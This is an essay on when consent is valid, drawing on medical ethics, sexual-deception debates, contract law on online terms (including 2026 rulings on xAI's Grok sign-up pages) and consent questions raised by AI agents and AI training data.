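# Valid consent under manipulation, delegation and AI intermediaries

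## What consent does and when it is valid

Consent is the agreement by which one person makes it permissible for another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Doctors need it before they operate, researchers before they experiment on people, and sexual partners before they touch. Political philosophers since John Locke have also used it to explain why governments may rule. Much of the detailed theory comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a consent requirement replaced trust in the doctor's judgement during the twentieth century, and the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Software now asks people to agree to things, and AI agents, which buy, post or accept terms on a user's behalf, can agree for them.

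Valid consent can determine whether an act wrongs the person it affects, even when nothing else about the act changes. A surgeon who cuts open a competent patient without his permission assaults him, but with his valid consent the same incision is ordinary surgery, as DeGrazia and Millum (2021) point out in *Autonomy*. Similarly, a guest and a trespasser may enter the same house and sit in the same chair, but only the trespasser wrongs the householder. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this the "moral magic" of consent. Simons quotes her 1996 description of it in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

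### A power to waive a claim

Philosophers explain the difference using rights. A claim is a right that one person holds against another, who has a corresponding duty. If a car's owner has a claim that a friend not take it, the friend has a duty not to take it. If the friend asks to borrow the car and the owner agrees, the owner waives the claim and the friend no longer has the duty. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses this case to introduce consent as a normative power, an ability to alter rights and duties directly by intending to do so and perhaps by saying so. Promising is another such power.

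A waiver of this kind is narrow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain description. The waiver releases only B, and only for the act under that description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to let that physician touch him for any other reason.

A waiver also does not make the act right overall. Renzo notes that even with the owner's consent, taking the car may be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. DeGrazia and Millum likewise distinguish valid consent from good choices. Someone may validly consent to a lip piercing and regret it, while a patient whose doctor tricks him into the treatment that is best for him has not validly consented to it. Consent is needed only where someone has a claim to waive. A researcher who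 takes notes on how people behave in a public place generally does not need their consent, because they have no right against being observed there.

Renzo traces the power to consent to the value of running one's own life. If a person could not waive her claims, she would be wronged every time she had an operation, got her plants watered or bought a pizza. He adds that consent also serves the person who receives it. Anyone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief that another person has consented risks wronging them, so people need a way to find out whether they have consent. In much of the theory of consent, the giver's interest in control conflicts with the receiver's interest in being able to rely on a "yes".

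### Assent and valid consent

Assent is the outward act of agreeing, such as a word, a signature or a click. Valid consent is agreement that changes what the other party may do, and a person can assent without giving it. In 1992 a stranger with a knife broke into Elizabeth Wilson's apartment in Texas. She feared both being stabbed and being infected, so she agreed to submit to intercourse if he wore a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape, and one participant later said that several members had taken the apparent bargain for consent.

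Hurd (2005) discusses the case in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen. Westen held that Wilson gave "factual" consent, because she chose intercourse over what she believed to be the alternatives, but that she lacked the freedom legal consent requires. Hurd agrees that the man had no justification but objects to calling Wilson's choice consent. In her view, acquiescence at knifepoint is not consent of any kind, because it gives an assailant no right to anything. The choice of word matters less than the inference the grand jurors seem to have drawn, that the man was free to act because Wilson said yes.

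Assent can fall short of consent even when no one makes a threat. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) describe patients who go along with a treatment plan much as a child submits to a school principal's spanking. These patients yield to someone else's authority and exercise none of their own. For Faden and Beauchamp, consenting means taking some responsibility for a proposal and giving another person the right to carry it out. They distinguish this sense of consent, an autonomous act, from another in which consent means satisfying an institution's rules.

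Either can exist without the other. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, Carol, who is nineteen, well informed and long prepared for the question, agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her decision is autonomous but has no legal effect. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. Faden and Beauchamp judge the rules by the standard of autonomous consent, but accept that rule-makers must also consider proof, efficiency and what they can fairly ask of professionals. A ticked box beside a website's terms is good evidence that someone followed a procedure but much weaker evidence that they made a decision.

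### Competence, information and voluntariness

Consent is usually considered valid when the person giving it is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. Lists of these conditions differ more in length than in content. DeGrazia and Millum count five elements because they divide information into disclosure and understanding and add the act of consenting, which may be a signature, a nod, or silence when a committee chair asks for objections. Faden and Beauchamp leave competence out of their definition of autonomous consent and treat it as a gatekeeping judgement about whom to ask.

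On one account, competence is the ability to perform a task, so calling someone incompetent means little unless the task is specified. A patient in an acute manic phase may be unable to decide about treatment but able to at other times. The ability also comes in degrees, but institutions need a yes-or-no answer, so they set a threshold and treat everyone above it alike. The law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*.

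The threshold is hard to set. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, examine a standard widely accepted in the United States, which requires the ability to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate one's own situation and reason about the options. They imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He cannot grasp that an early-stage drug trial is meant to find out what the drug does to the body, and remains convinced that it will cure him. The standard bars him from enrolling on his own consent, which seems right. But it also bars him from giving blood, as he has done for years, merely because he cannot keep in mind how giving blood differs from giving plasma.

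They split competence into two rights. The power to waive a claim requires only the capacity to value things. The claim that others not overrule one's decision for one's own good also requires the capacity to be responsible for that decision. Someone like Medhi might then give a valid "yes" that his carers may still override in his interest. The argument relies on intuitions about a handful of cases, and a reader who does not share them will see less need for the split. If the argument is correct, however, consent can be valid without settling whether to act on it.

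Writers disagree over whether the person consenting must understand the relevant information or only have had a fair chance to. Faden and Beauchamp require understanding, observing that a physician undergoing a procedure can give well-informed consent without being told anything. DeGrazia and Millum put more weight on disclosure, because a consent-seeker who withholds relevant facts takes illegitimate control of the decision. They require the person consenting to understand only that she is consenting, how she signals it, and what the other party will be allowed to do.

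For DeGrazia and Millum, consent is voluntary when it is given intentionally and free of another's illegitimate control. A woman who agrees to a medical procedure because she fears what her husband will do if she refuses does not meet this condition. A feeble threat about something trivial may not undo consent, and they admit that the cut-off is a matter of judgement. Threats and outright lies are the clear cases of illegitimate control, but theorists agree much less about manipulation.

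### Scope and withdrawal

Valid consent covers only certain acts, purposes and times, which make up its scope. Suppose the owner of a summer house tells a friend that he may stay there while she is away. May he bring his partner or his dog? Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses this example to explain the answers that the philosopher Tom Dougherty compares. One is that consent covers whatever the owner intends to permit. Another adds that the friend must have correctly understood her intention. Dougherty rejects both because of cases involving mistakes. If the owner says "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, and the dog is a Labrador, the Labrador still seems welcome, although she never meant to permit it.

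On Dougherty's own principle, an act falls within the scope of consent if the reliable evidence, including evidence that the friend has a duty to gather, sufficiently supports interpreting the owner as permitting it. How much support is sufficient depends partly on how harmful a misunderstanding would be. Woodard objects that this would be hard for anyone to apply in a real dispute, since it requires weighing conventions, past dealings, personality and stakes all at once. The objection has force when the principle is used to settle disputes after the act. The principle is easier to apply beforehand, because the friend can often fulfil the duty to gather evidence by asking the owner.

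Consent may also fail to cover a new purpose. DeGrazia and Millum describe a researcher who collected blood samples for diabetes research and ten years later wants to use them to study heart disease and mood disorders. If the consent form clearly restricted the research, she does not have consent for the new study. She should ask the donors again if they are easy to reach. Otherwise, the study has to be valuable enough to outweigh the wrong of going ahead without their consent.

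Consent can also end when the giver withdraws it. A patient who has agreed several times and then changes her mind has withdrawn her permission, and participants in medical research have a specific right to leave at any point. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable, because it exists partly to protect bodily integrity, and suggests that different norms may govern consent to the use of property. Ordinary practice fits this suggestion, since people can't recover something they have sold simply by changing their mind. Personal data fits neither model well, because withdrawing permission doesn't take back a passport number that has already been shared.

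### Whether consent is in the mind or in the message

Philosophers also disagree about what a person must do to consent. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that words or gestures are only evidence of it. Hurd agrees, and discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case. In Hurd's account, a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that she was about to get an injection. The doctor had good reason to think that she agreed. Hurd concludes that he still violated her rights, because she never chose the injection, but that he should be excused because the mistake was not his fault.

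Opponents of the mental-state view hold that consent must be communicated because it alters a relation between two people. Dougherty, in an argument that Renzo reports, compares it with promising. A promise turns a permission into a duty, and consent does the reverse. Nobody can make a promise without communicating it, so the same should hold for consent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that promises require communication but deny that consent does. Defenders of the mental-state view instead compare consent with abandoning property, which they say requires only a decision. Renzo objects that both comparisons assume what they are meant to prove. He seems to be right, because a person will find promising the closer parallel only if she already thinks that consent requires communication.

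Renzo starts instead from the purpose of the power to consent. If consent took effect only once the other person had understood it, an email stuck in a spam filter would leave the sender unable to permit anything, and her control over her rights would depend on luck. If a private thought were always enough, the other person could not tell whether he was doing wrong. Renzo therefore distinguishes full consent, which requires both the mental state and a recipient who is sensitive to it, from defective consent, which consists of the mental state alone. His example is a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and silently waives his claim to it. Renzo argues that the waiver spares the father the wrong of theft, but that something is still owed, such as an apology or explanation. He concedes that people will disagree about the case.

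Medical practice requires at least some outward expression of consent, even if the patient merely does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Whichever theory is correct, a consent-seeker can judge consent only by outward signs. Software that records a click has much the same limitation as the doctor in *O'Brien*, and it usually has no view of the person's face.

### Having the capacity to decide and using it

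People who are competent to make a decision do not always use that ability. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) gives the example of someone who could work out 24 × 7 but guesses instead. In a story written for the paper's experiments on ordinary judgements, a doctor offers Marvin elective surgery for his ankle pain. Marvin is fully able to weigh the pros and cons but agrees without considering them.

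Marvin's consent is of doubtful validity if valid consent requires an autonomous decision, but it is valid if he needs only the capacity to make one. Faden and Beauchamp lean towards the first view, since they ask whether the particular act was substantially autonomous, though a patient who understood the explanation and then answered on impulse might still pass their test. DeGrazia and Millum lean towards the second. They hold that a competent adult's authority over his own life includes the right to decide foolishly and to ignore available information.

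The argument for the stricter view is that consent deserves respect because it expresses a person's will, and a thoughtless "yes" expresses little of it. But the person who receives consent has an interest in knowing whether it is valid. A surgeon can check that Marvin is competent and explain the risks to him, but she cannot check how hard he thought. That seems a strong reason why validity should not depend on the quality of his reasoning, at least when he had a real opportunity to reason. The reason is weaker when the opportunity is only nominal, as with long online terms that users cannot negotiate.

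### Three positions for an AI system

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies these ideas to AI agents. In his example, an agent posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice may have already agreed, but the picture also involves her friends' privacy, so the agent needs their consent as well. Singh wants designers to be able to check an agent's decisions about when to give consent, obtain it or act on the consent of others.

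An AI system may ask for consent, give it or act on it, and each role raises different questions. A system that asks for consent is a consent-seeker or works for one, so it raises the familiar questions about disclosure and pressure. A system that gives consent does so for a principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and the validity of that consent depends on her authorisation, meaning her permission for the system to do that kind of act. When a system acts on consent it has received, the difficulty is usually in determining the scope of the consent, meaning what the person permitted, for what purpose, and whether the permission still stands.

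A single errand can involve all of them. Ana tells an AI agent to book her and her brother a weekend in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent finds a trip within the budget, but it has to accept a page of terms before it can pay. A box for travel insurance is already ticked, the fare is non-refundable, and the form has fields for the brother's passport data.

Ana's instruction gives the agent her consent to the destination, the travellers and the price limit, but leaves everything else on the page open. If the agent accepts the terms, it will agree on Ana's behalf to conditions she has not seen. If it leaves the insurance box as it is, she will pay for cover that nobody chose, and the total may still be within her 600-euro limit. She could not get a refund on the fare if she changed her mind on Friday. The passport data is her brother's, and he has told the agent nothing and may not have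 told Ana that she can arrange things for him. The agent could ask him, but it would then be seeking consent as well as receiving it, and would have to decide what to tell him about the site requesting his details.

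## What a person must know before agreeing

Before Ana's brother can agree to share his passport details, the agent has to tell him something about the request, and he has to understand some of it. Disclosure is what a consent-seeker must tell the consent-giver, and understanding is what the consent-giver must grasp. Codes of research ethics usually require participants to understand the same information that researchers must disclose. Guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, for example, list 26 items that researchers must explain to participants, and require researchers to make sure that participants have adequately understood the information.

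By that standard, many people in clinical trials have not given valid consent. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29 per cent believed that the trial treatment was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer and another 40 per cent were unsure. Almost two thirds did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Experts do not always apply the standard. One panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before joining research with stored tissue samples, then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand them all. For several of those facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who did not understand them. Millum and Bromwich think this reluctance may be justified,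 because disclosure and understanding guard against different failures.

### Telling and understanding

Millum and Bromwich's main argument compares two trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer agrees. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. The volunteer hears and understands the same things in each trial, yet his consent seems valid when nobody knew about C and invalid when the researcher hid it. His understanding therefore cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to the illegitimate control described earlier, because the researcher held back a risk that she had reason to think mattered to him.

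*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) argues that someone asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. In one example, a patient named Miguel is so anxious around beards that he would have refused to join a study if he had known that its lead investigator had one. His doctor knew about the beard but had no reason to think it mattered, so Miguel's consent is valid. But a researcher who hides a serious risk from a volunteer controls his decision, even if she only wants to spare him worry. So does a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish.

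Understanding requires much less. The consent-giver only needs to know that he is consenting, how to consent, and what he is consenting to, as DeGrazia and Millum also hold. It can be hard to tell what he is consenting to. For example, Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy when his doctor asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm. He pictures the thin needle used for a blood test, but she uses a much wider one, which he would have refused if he had seen it. Millum and Bromwich hold that what he consented to depends on what he and the doctor communicated. In their view, if Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he permitted the wide one, even if it surprised him. If he thought she meant a thin needle and she meant the wide one, he permitted nothing.

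On Millum and Bromwich's account, Miguel does not have to understand the risks for his consent to be valid. In another version of his story, his doctor carefully explains the risks of an experimental cancer injection, and a week later he says that it must be safe because she is a doctor. His consent still meets their conditions. They accept that doctors may have a separate duty to help patients decide well, but breaching it would not make the injection an assault. That seems right when the doctor has explained the risks properly and sees no sign of confusion, but it is less convincing when the person seeking consent knows that her explanations regularly fail. Millum and Bromwich agree that researchers who keep using methods they know confuse people, when better ones are available, risk exerting the kind of control that invalidates consent.

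### Ignorance and autonomy

Faden and Beauchamp gave a different reason for informing patients. They held that people who act on false beliefs about relevant facts are less than fully autonomous. Taylor (2024) denies this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, where he understands autonomy as directing oneself. His example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from cartoons and thinks they are a few inches long. When Seamus meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. His belief is false because of how big raccoons are, and Taylor argues that facts about raccoons cannot determine whether Seamus directed himself. Deception is different, because a deceiver who means to control someone's decision and succeeds directs it in that person's place.

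Taylor thinks patients still need information because consent depends on the world being as the consent-giver believes it to be. Suppose a woman believes that nobody should intentionally break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat, and her doctor does not notice the mistake. She directed her own decision, but when she wakes up with an incision, she can rightly deny that she consented to it. Millum and Bromwich could agree, because she and the doctor never shared an understanding of what he would do to her body.

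Taylor's argument succeeds if autonomy is only self-direction. Anyone who thinks it also includes being able to pursue one's aims effectively will say that Seamus's mistake reduced his autonomy. But Taylor has a good reply to the view that autonomy requires knowing every relevant fact. Someone who prefers Jack but agrees to date Jill, not knowing that Jack is available, has hardly lost control of his decision.

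### Lies about deal-breakers

The strictest well-known view of deception comes from Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, written before he developed the account of scope described earlier. He opposes what he calls the Lenient Thesis, that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about such things as hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. A deal-breaker, in his sense, is a feature of an act that makes a person unwilling, all things considered, to take part. One of his examples has nothing to do with sex. Someone offers to dye a friend's hair chestnut but secretly uses pink dye. The friend permitted chestnut, so she did not validly consent to what happened. His argument runs roughly as follows:

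1. People have rights over their bodies and property, and they waive particular rights by consenting.
2. They waive only the rights that they intend to waive.
3. A person who would refuse an act if she knew about one of its features does not intend to permit the act with that feature.
4. So if someone hides a deal-breaker from her, she has not validly consented to what happens.
5. It is seriously wrong to have sex with a person who has not validly consented.
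6. So it is seriously wrong to deceive a person into sex about any deal-breaker, however trivial it seems.

*Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) accepts the conclusion but rejects the third step, which would invalidate consent even when nobody lies. In one of Dougherty's own cases, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that Stalin once owned them, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepted that Courtney's consent was invalid and said that Candace's justifiable ignorance excused her.

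Bromwich and Millum reply that people have a duty to check when there is a substantial chance that consent is invalid, as a doctor must when a patient seems confused after a head injury. Two people on a first date can be fairly sure that one of them has some trait or opinion that would put the other off. On Dougherty's view, they would have to spend an hour or so going through possible deal-breakers before having sex. His view would also count some regretted sex as a violation. Someone who knowingly sleeps with a married man, and finds the guilt far worse than she expected, would turn out never to have consented.

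Their own argument concerns control:

1. A person's right to make a decision includes a claim that others not control it illegitimately.
2. Someone who gets agreement by lying about a fact that she has reason to think decisive controls the decision.
3. She has no more right to control it by lying than by making threats.
4. So the agreement is not voluntary, and it is not valid consent.

Other critics defend the Lenient Thesis. Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, holds that lies, like threats, can undermine voluntariness to different degrees. According to Bromwich and Millum, he considers a deal-breaker weak if the person would have overlooked it in slightly different circumstances. They answer that the liar has just as much control over the actual decision whether the deal-breaker is weak or strong. But in their 2021 paper they write that control comes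 in degrees and that some illegitimate control may be compatible with valid consent, which concedes part of Manson's position. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, adds that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, its effect on consent may not be the only reason.

A medical case from Taylor shows how the two numbered arguments differ. A patient tells his doctor that he will not take any drug with sexual side effects. She thinks that his high blood pressure must be treated, so she prescribes a drug that often causes erectile dysfunction and tells him that it has no such effect. His consent is invalid on both arguments. If she had sincerely believed what she told him, his consent would still be invalid on Dougherty's argument, though she would be excused. Bromwich and Millum's argument would then give no reason to doubt that his consent was valid.

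Taylor also mentions a man who buys a forged Van Gogh drawing, believing it genuine. If the dealer knows about the forgery, the sale fails on both arguments. If the forger fooled the dealer too, only Dougherty's argument counts against the sale. That result is more natural, because most people would expect even an honest dealer to return the money.

Bromwich and Millum could explain the refund even if nobody lied. Buyer and dealer both understood that they were trading a Van Gogh, and the buyer never agreed to buy anything else. The patient likewise told his doctor what he would not accept. A stated condition can limit the scope of a person's consent even when everyone is honest. Candace, by contrast, had no way of knowing that Courtney objected to Stalin's skis. This account keeps much of what is plausible in Dougherty's argument without requiring anyone to search for unstated objections.

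### Lies about the act and lies about the reasons

The law often treats some lies as more damaging to consent than others. Fraud in the factum is a lie about what an act or document is, as when a lender gives a customer a loan guarantee to sign and calls it a receipt. Fraud in the inducement is a lie about the reasons for agreeing, as when a dealer lies about a car's mileage. The customer does not know what she is signing, whereas the buyer knows that he is signing a contract for a car but has been misled about whether it is a good deal. In contract law the guarantee is generally void, as though nobody had signed it, while the sale is voidable, meaning that it stands unless the buyer cancels it.

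Criminal law has traditionally been more tolerant of lies about reasons. In *Boro v. Superior Court*, a 1985 California case, a man posing as a doctor persuaded a woman that sex with a stranger would cure her of a deadly disease. The appeal court blocked a rape charge because she had known she was agreeing to sex. Dougherty takes no position on what the law should be but reports practical reasons for leniency, including the difficulty of proving who said what and of writing a law that covers only serious lies. In surveys, many laypeople also say that victims of fraud consented.

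The legal distinction roughly matches the one between understanding and disclosure. A person deceived about the act does not know what she is permitting, while a person deceived about the reasons does know but has lost control of the decision. The match is imperfect because the same lie can fit either description. Bromwich and Millum imagine a woman who collects fifty dollars from a man for child refugees and keeps it. The donor knew he was handing her fifty dollars, which suggests a lie about reasons, but he thought he was giving it to refugees, which suggests a lie about the act. The distinction may help courts choose a remedy, but it is a poor guide to whether the donor validly consented.

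### Terms that nobody reads

Companies rarely lie outright in their online terms of service. They disclose everything, but hardly anyone reads it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

Courts enforce unread terms because contract law judges agreement mainly by outward signs. A company with millions of customers cannot find out what each of them has read, and a customer who clicks to agree after having a chance to read the terms gives it reason to think he accepts them. In the United States, federal courts apply state contract law to this question. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, repeated this rule in a dispute over the alarm company SimpliSafe's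 terms. Under California law, a user who never saw the terms is still bound if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and he did something that unambiguously showed assent.

Courts routinely enforce clickwrap, where the user must accept a website's terms by ticking a box or pressing "I agree". They seldom enforce browsewrap, where the company merely posts a link to its terms and treats use of the site as acceptance. Most of the litigation is about sign-in wrap, which falls between the two: the user presses a button to do something else, such as create an account, and nearby text states that doing so also accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce sign-in wrap terms. According to LexPlug's *Katherine Chabolla v. Classpass, Inc*, the decision requires websites to tell users explicitly that clicking a particular button counts as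 assent.

Small details can decide these cases. In *Morrison v. Yippee Entertainment*, also from 2025, the same court upheld terms behind a bright blue link on a white background, directly above the "Start subscription" button, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*. The results can be hard to reconcile. The same blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* expresses surprise that another judge enforced ClassPass's terms against a different customer a year after *Chabolla*.

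### The Grok rulings

Two 2026 rulings applied these rules to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Austin Skaggs alleged that xAI had passed his private queries to third parties. xAI asked the California court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. On 13 August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused, holding that Skaggs had never agreed to those terms.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page. It had a black background and four buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was the line "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey sentence stating that users who continued agreed to the terms. The links in that sentence were white and underlined. Freeman reasoned that a new user needs only one button and has no reason to read past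 a line meant for existing users. The links' white color also did little to distinguish them, since other text on the page was white.

xAI argued that Skaggs had agreed again each time he sent Grok a message. But the chat page had its notice at the bottom, far below the box for typing queries, and its links were not even underlined. The company did win one point. Skaggs had chosen to open an optional account and had used it repeatedly for sensitive matters, so he should have expected some terms to apply. Freeman held that this expectation could not make up for a notice that he was unlikely to see.

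*Rose v. SpaceXAI*, decided on 22 October, reached the same result in a dispute over paid Grok subscriptions. The customers alleged that the company had tricked them into automatic renewals, and the company tried to send the case to arbitration. Rose had opened a free account by pressing "Sign up with email". Goldman (2026) reports in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* that the court held Rose had no reason to read further after pressing the button, and noted that xAI let people create accounts without checking that they knew about the terms. A week earlier, a federal court in New York had enforced the terms of the social network X against a user who signed up near a blue, underlined link and later clicked "Got it" on a notice of changes. Goldman doubts that clicking "Got it" amounts to accepting an offer.

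The Grok rulings protect only part of what Millum and Bromwich require. Users who see a conspicuous notice learn that they are agreeing and which click will do it, but not what they are permitting. If xAI had made Skaggs tick a box, its terms would probably have bound him even if he never learned that they required lawsuits to be filed in Texas. Enforcing such a clause may be a fair way to run mass commerce, but a person who ticks a box does not necessarily give valid consent to every use of his private information described behind the link, particularly if the company knows that almost nobody reads it. Treating the tick as valid consent would be close to letting the researcher explain risks in a language that the volunteer does not speak. When software accepts the terms, a human may never see even the notice.

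Terms also change after people have accepted them. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, tenants had ticked a box to use a rent-payment website. Under the site's terms, each visit bound them to the version in force that day, so they could not read a new version on the site without being bound by it. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* reports that a divided federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company could rewrite its own obligations at will.

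### Uses that nobody can foresee

Sometimes the terms stay the same while technology changes what they would permit. In a lawsuit over sexualised images made with Grok, the people depicted dispute that xAI's sign-up terms bind them. According to KQED, one of them opened his account in March 2009, when nobody could have typed a request and received a realistic fake photograph of him.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to have their data used to train AI but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a model might later produce from it. They describe a voice actor who records audiobook narration. The resulting model could imitate him endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or spreading hate speech. Personal data can also reveal things that people never meant to share. In a well-known example, the American retailer Target inferred that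 a teenager was pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew about the pregnancy.

The voice actor permitted narration, so a political endorsement is outside the scope of his consent whether or not he could have predicted it. This case does not need a new theory of consent. A contract allowing any use of his voice is harder to judge. Pistilli and Trevelin hold that informed consent is impossible in such conditions, but drug-trial volunteers can validly accept risks that nobody yet knows about, which suggests otherwise. The comparison does not excuse a company that can predict the kinds of use, if not the particular recordings. If the company expects customers to make political advertisements with the voice, the actor would want to know that before signing.

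The comparison is weaker still because the actor cannot withdraw as easily. A volunteer who learns of a new danger can stop taking the drug. The actor can refuse to make more recordings, but those he has already made continue to affect what the model produces. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing the recordings' influence may require retraining the whole model, which is slow and expensive and may not remove it completely. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated agreements with two AI voice companies that let performers opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Such limits make open-ended consent easier to defend, provided that the company can still enforce them once other people have the model.

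## When pressure, manipulation and nudging defeat consent

Elizabeth Wilson understood what the man with the knife wanted, so more information would not have helped her. Her agreement did not give him permission because he threatened her. Other kinds of influence are harder to judge. A doctor may rely on a patient's wish to please her, or choose the wording that makes surgery sound safest, while the patient understands the facts and remains free to refuse.

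### Threats and hard choices

In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) define coercion as proposing to make someone worse off unless he complies. A robber who demands Rebecca's money at gunpoint coerces her, even though handing over her wallet is rational, so a threat can defeat consent without clouding the victim's thinking. They hold that a threat defeats consent at roughly the point where it relieves the victim of responsibility for complying. Nobody blames a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber, because he has no reasonable alternative. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water is far too mild to defeat consent.

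But the lack of a reasonable alternative cannot be the whole explanation. A patient with a burst appendix has no reasonable alternative to surgery, yet he can validly consent to it. Unlike Rebecca, he faces a danger that nobody created to make him agree. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener makes a similar point about selling a sofa. An owner who is behind on his mortgage may find it almost impossible to turn down a million pounds, while a brave owner may find it fairly easy to defy a threat of a beating. But if each gives in, only the owner who took the money has validly agreed to sell. The other owner was entitled to keep his sofa and stay unhurt, and the threat took that option away.

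Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. Mandava and Millum distinguish two baselines, what would normally happen and what ought to happen. Suppose a company tells a customer that it will delete her stored family photographs unless she lets it train an AI model on them. If she refuses, she will be worse off than she would normally be, so by the first baseline the company is threatening her. By the second, the answer depends on whether she has a right to continued storage, for instance because the company promised it. A new company that offers her storage only if she allows the training is not threatening her by either baseline, even if she dislikes the terms.

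Sometimes a third party makes the threat. *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* describes a woman who chooses breast reconstruction because her partner threatens to leave her if she does not, and calls this coercion. That is debatable, because he has a right to leave. A threat to beat her would clearly be coercion, as in DeGrazia and Millum's example of the woman who fears her husband.

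The surgeon in that case has threatened nobody. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, the woman's consent is invalid no matter who controlled her decision. Kiener describes a different view, traced to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, on which consent fails when the recipient disqualifies himself by the way he obtains it. An innocent surgeon has not disqualified herself, so the consent would seem to stand. This view protects people who rely on a "yes" in good faith, but it implies that the woman gave permission for an operation she accepted only to avoid a beating. It seems better to hold that the surgeon lacked valid consent but was not to blame if she had no way of knowing, much as Hurd says of the doctor in *O'Brien*.

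A surgeon who discovers the threat has a harder decision, because refusing to operate might expose the woman to the beating. The surgeon can speak to her alone, postpone the operation and help her find protection. If none of that works and the woman still asks for surgery, operating may be the least harmful course. But the surgeon's justification would then be protecting her patient, and it would cover only what the woman's safety requires.

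### What counts as manipulation

People often influence each other without threats or arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, calculated charm and making someone doubt her own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what makes all of these manipulative, but most definitions refer to trickery, pressure or bypassing reason.

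The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version of this idea, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. That definition excludes a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because they know exactly what he is doing and why. A broader version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include dressing up for a job interview. Renzo proposes that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so a victim can still be reasoning, but badly. According to the encyclopedia, he still has to specify which reasons count.

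On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he fills Othello with baseless suspicion. The account has trouble classing emotional blackmail as manipulation, because a man who truthfully warns his friend that he will sulk for a week if she goes out has not tricked her. Its defenders also disagree about what makes a mental state faulty. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that a danger is serious and frightens a patient with it. The patient's fear is objectively unwarranted but appropriate by the doctor's standard, so only some versions of the account would class the doctor as a manipulator.

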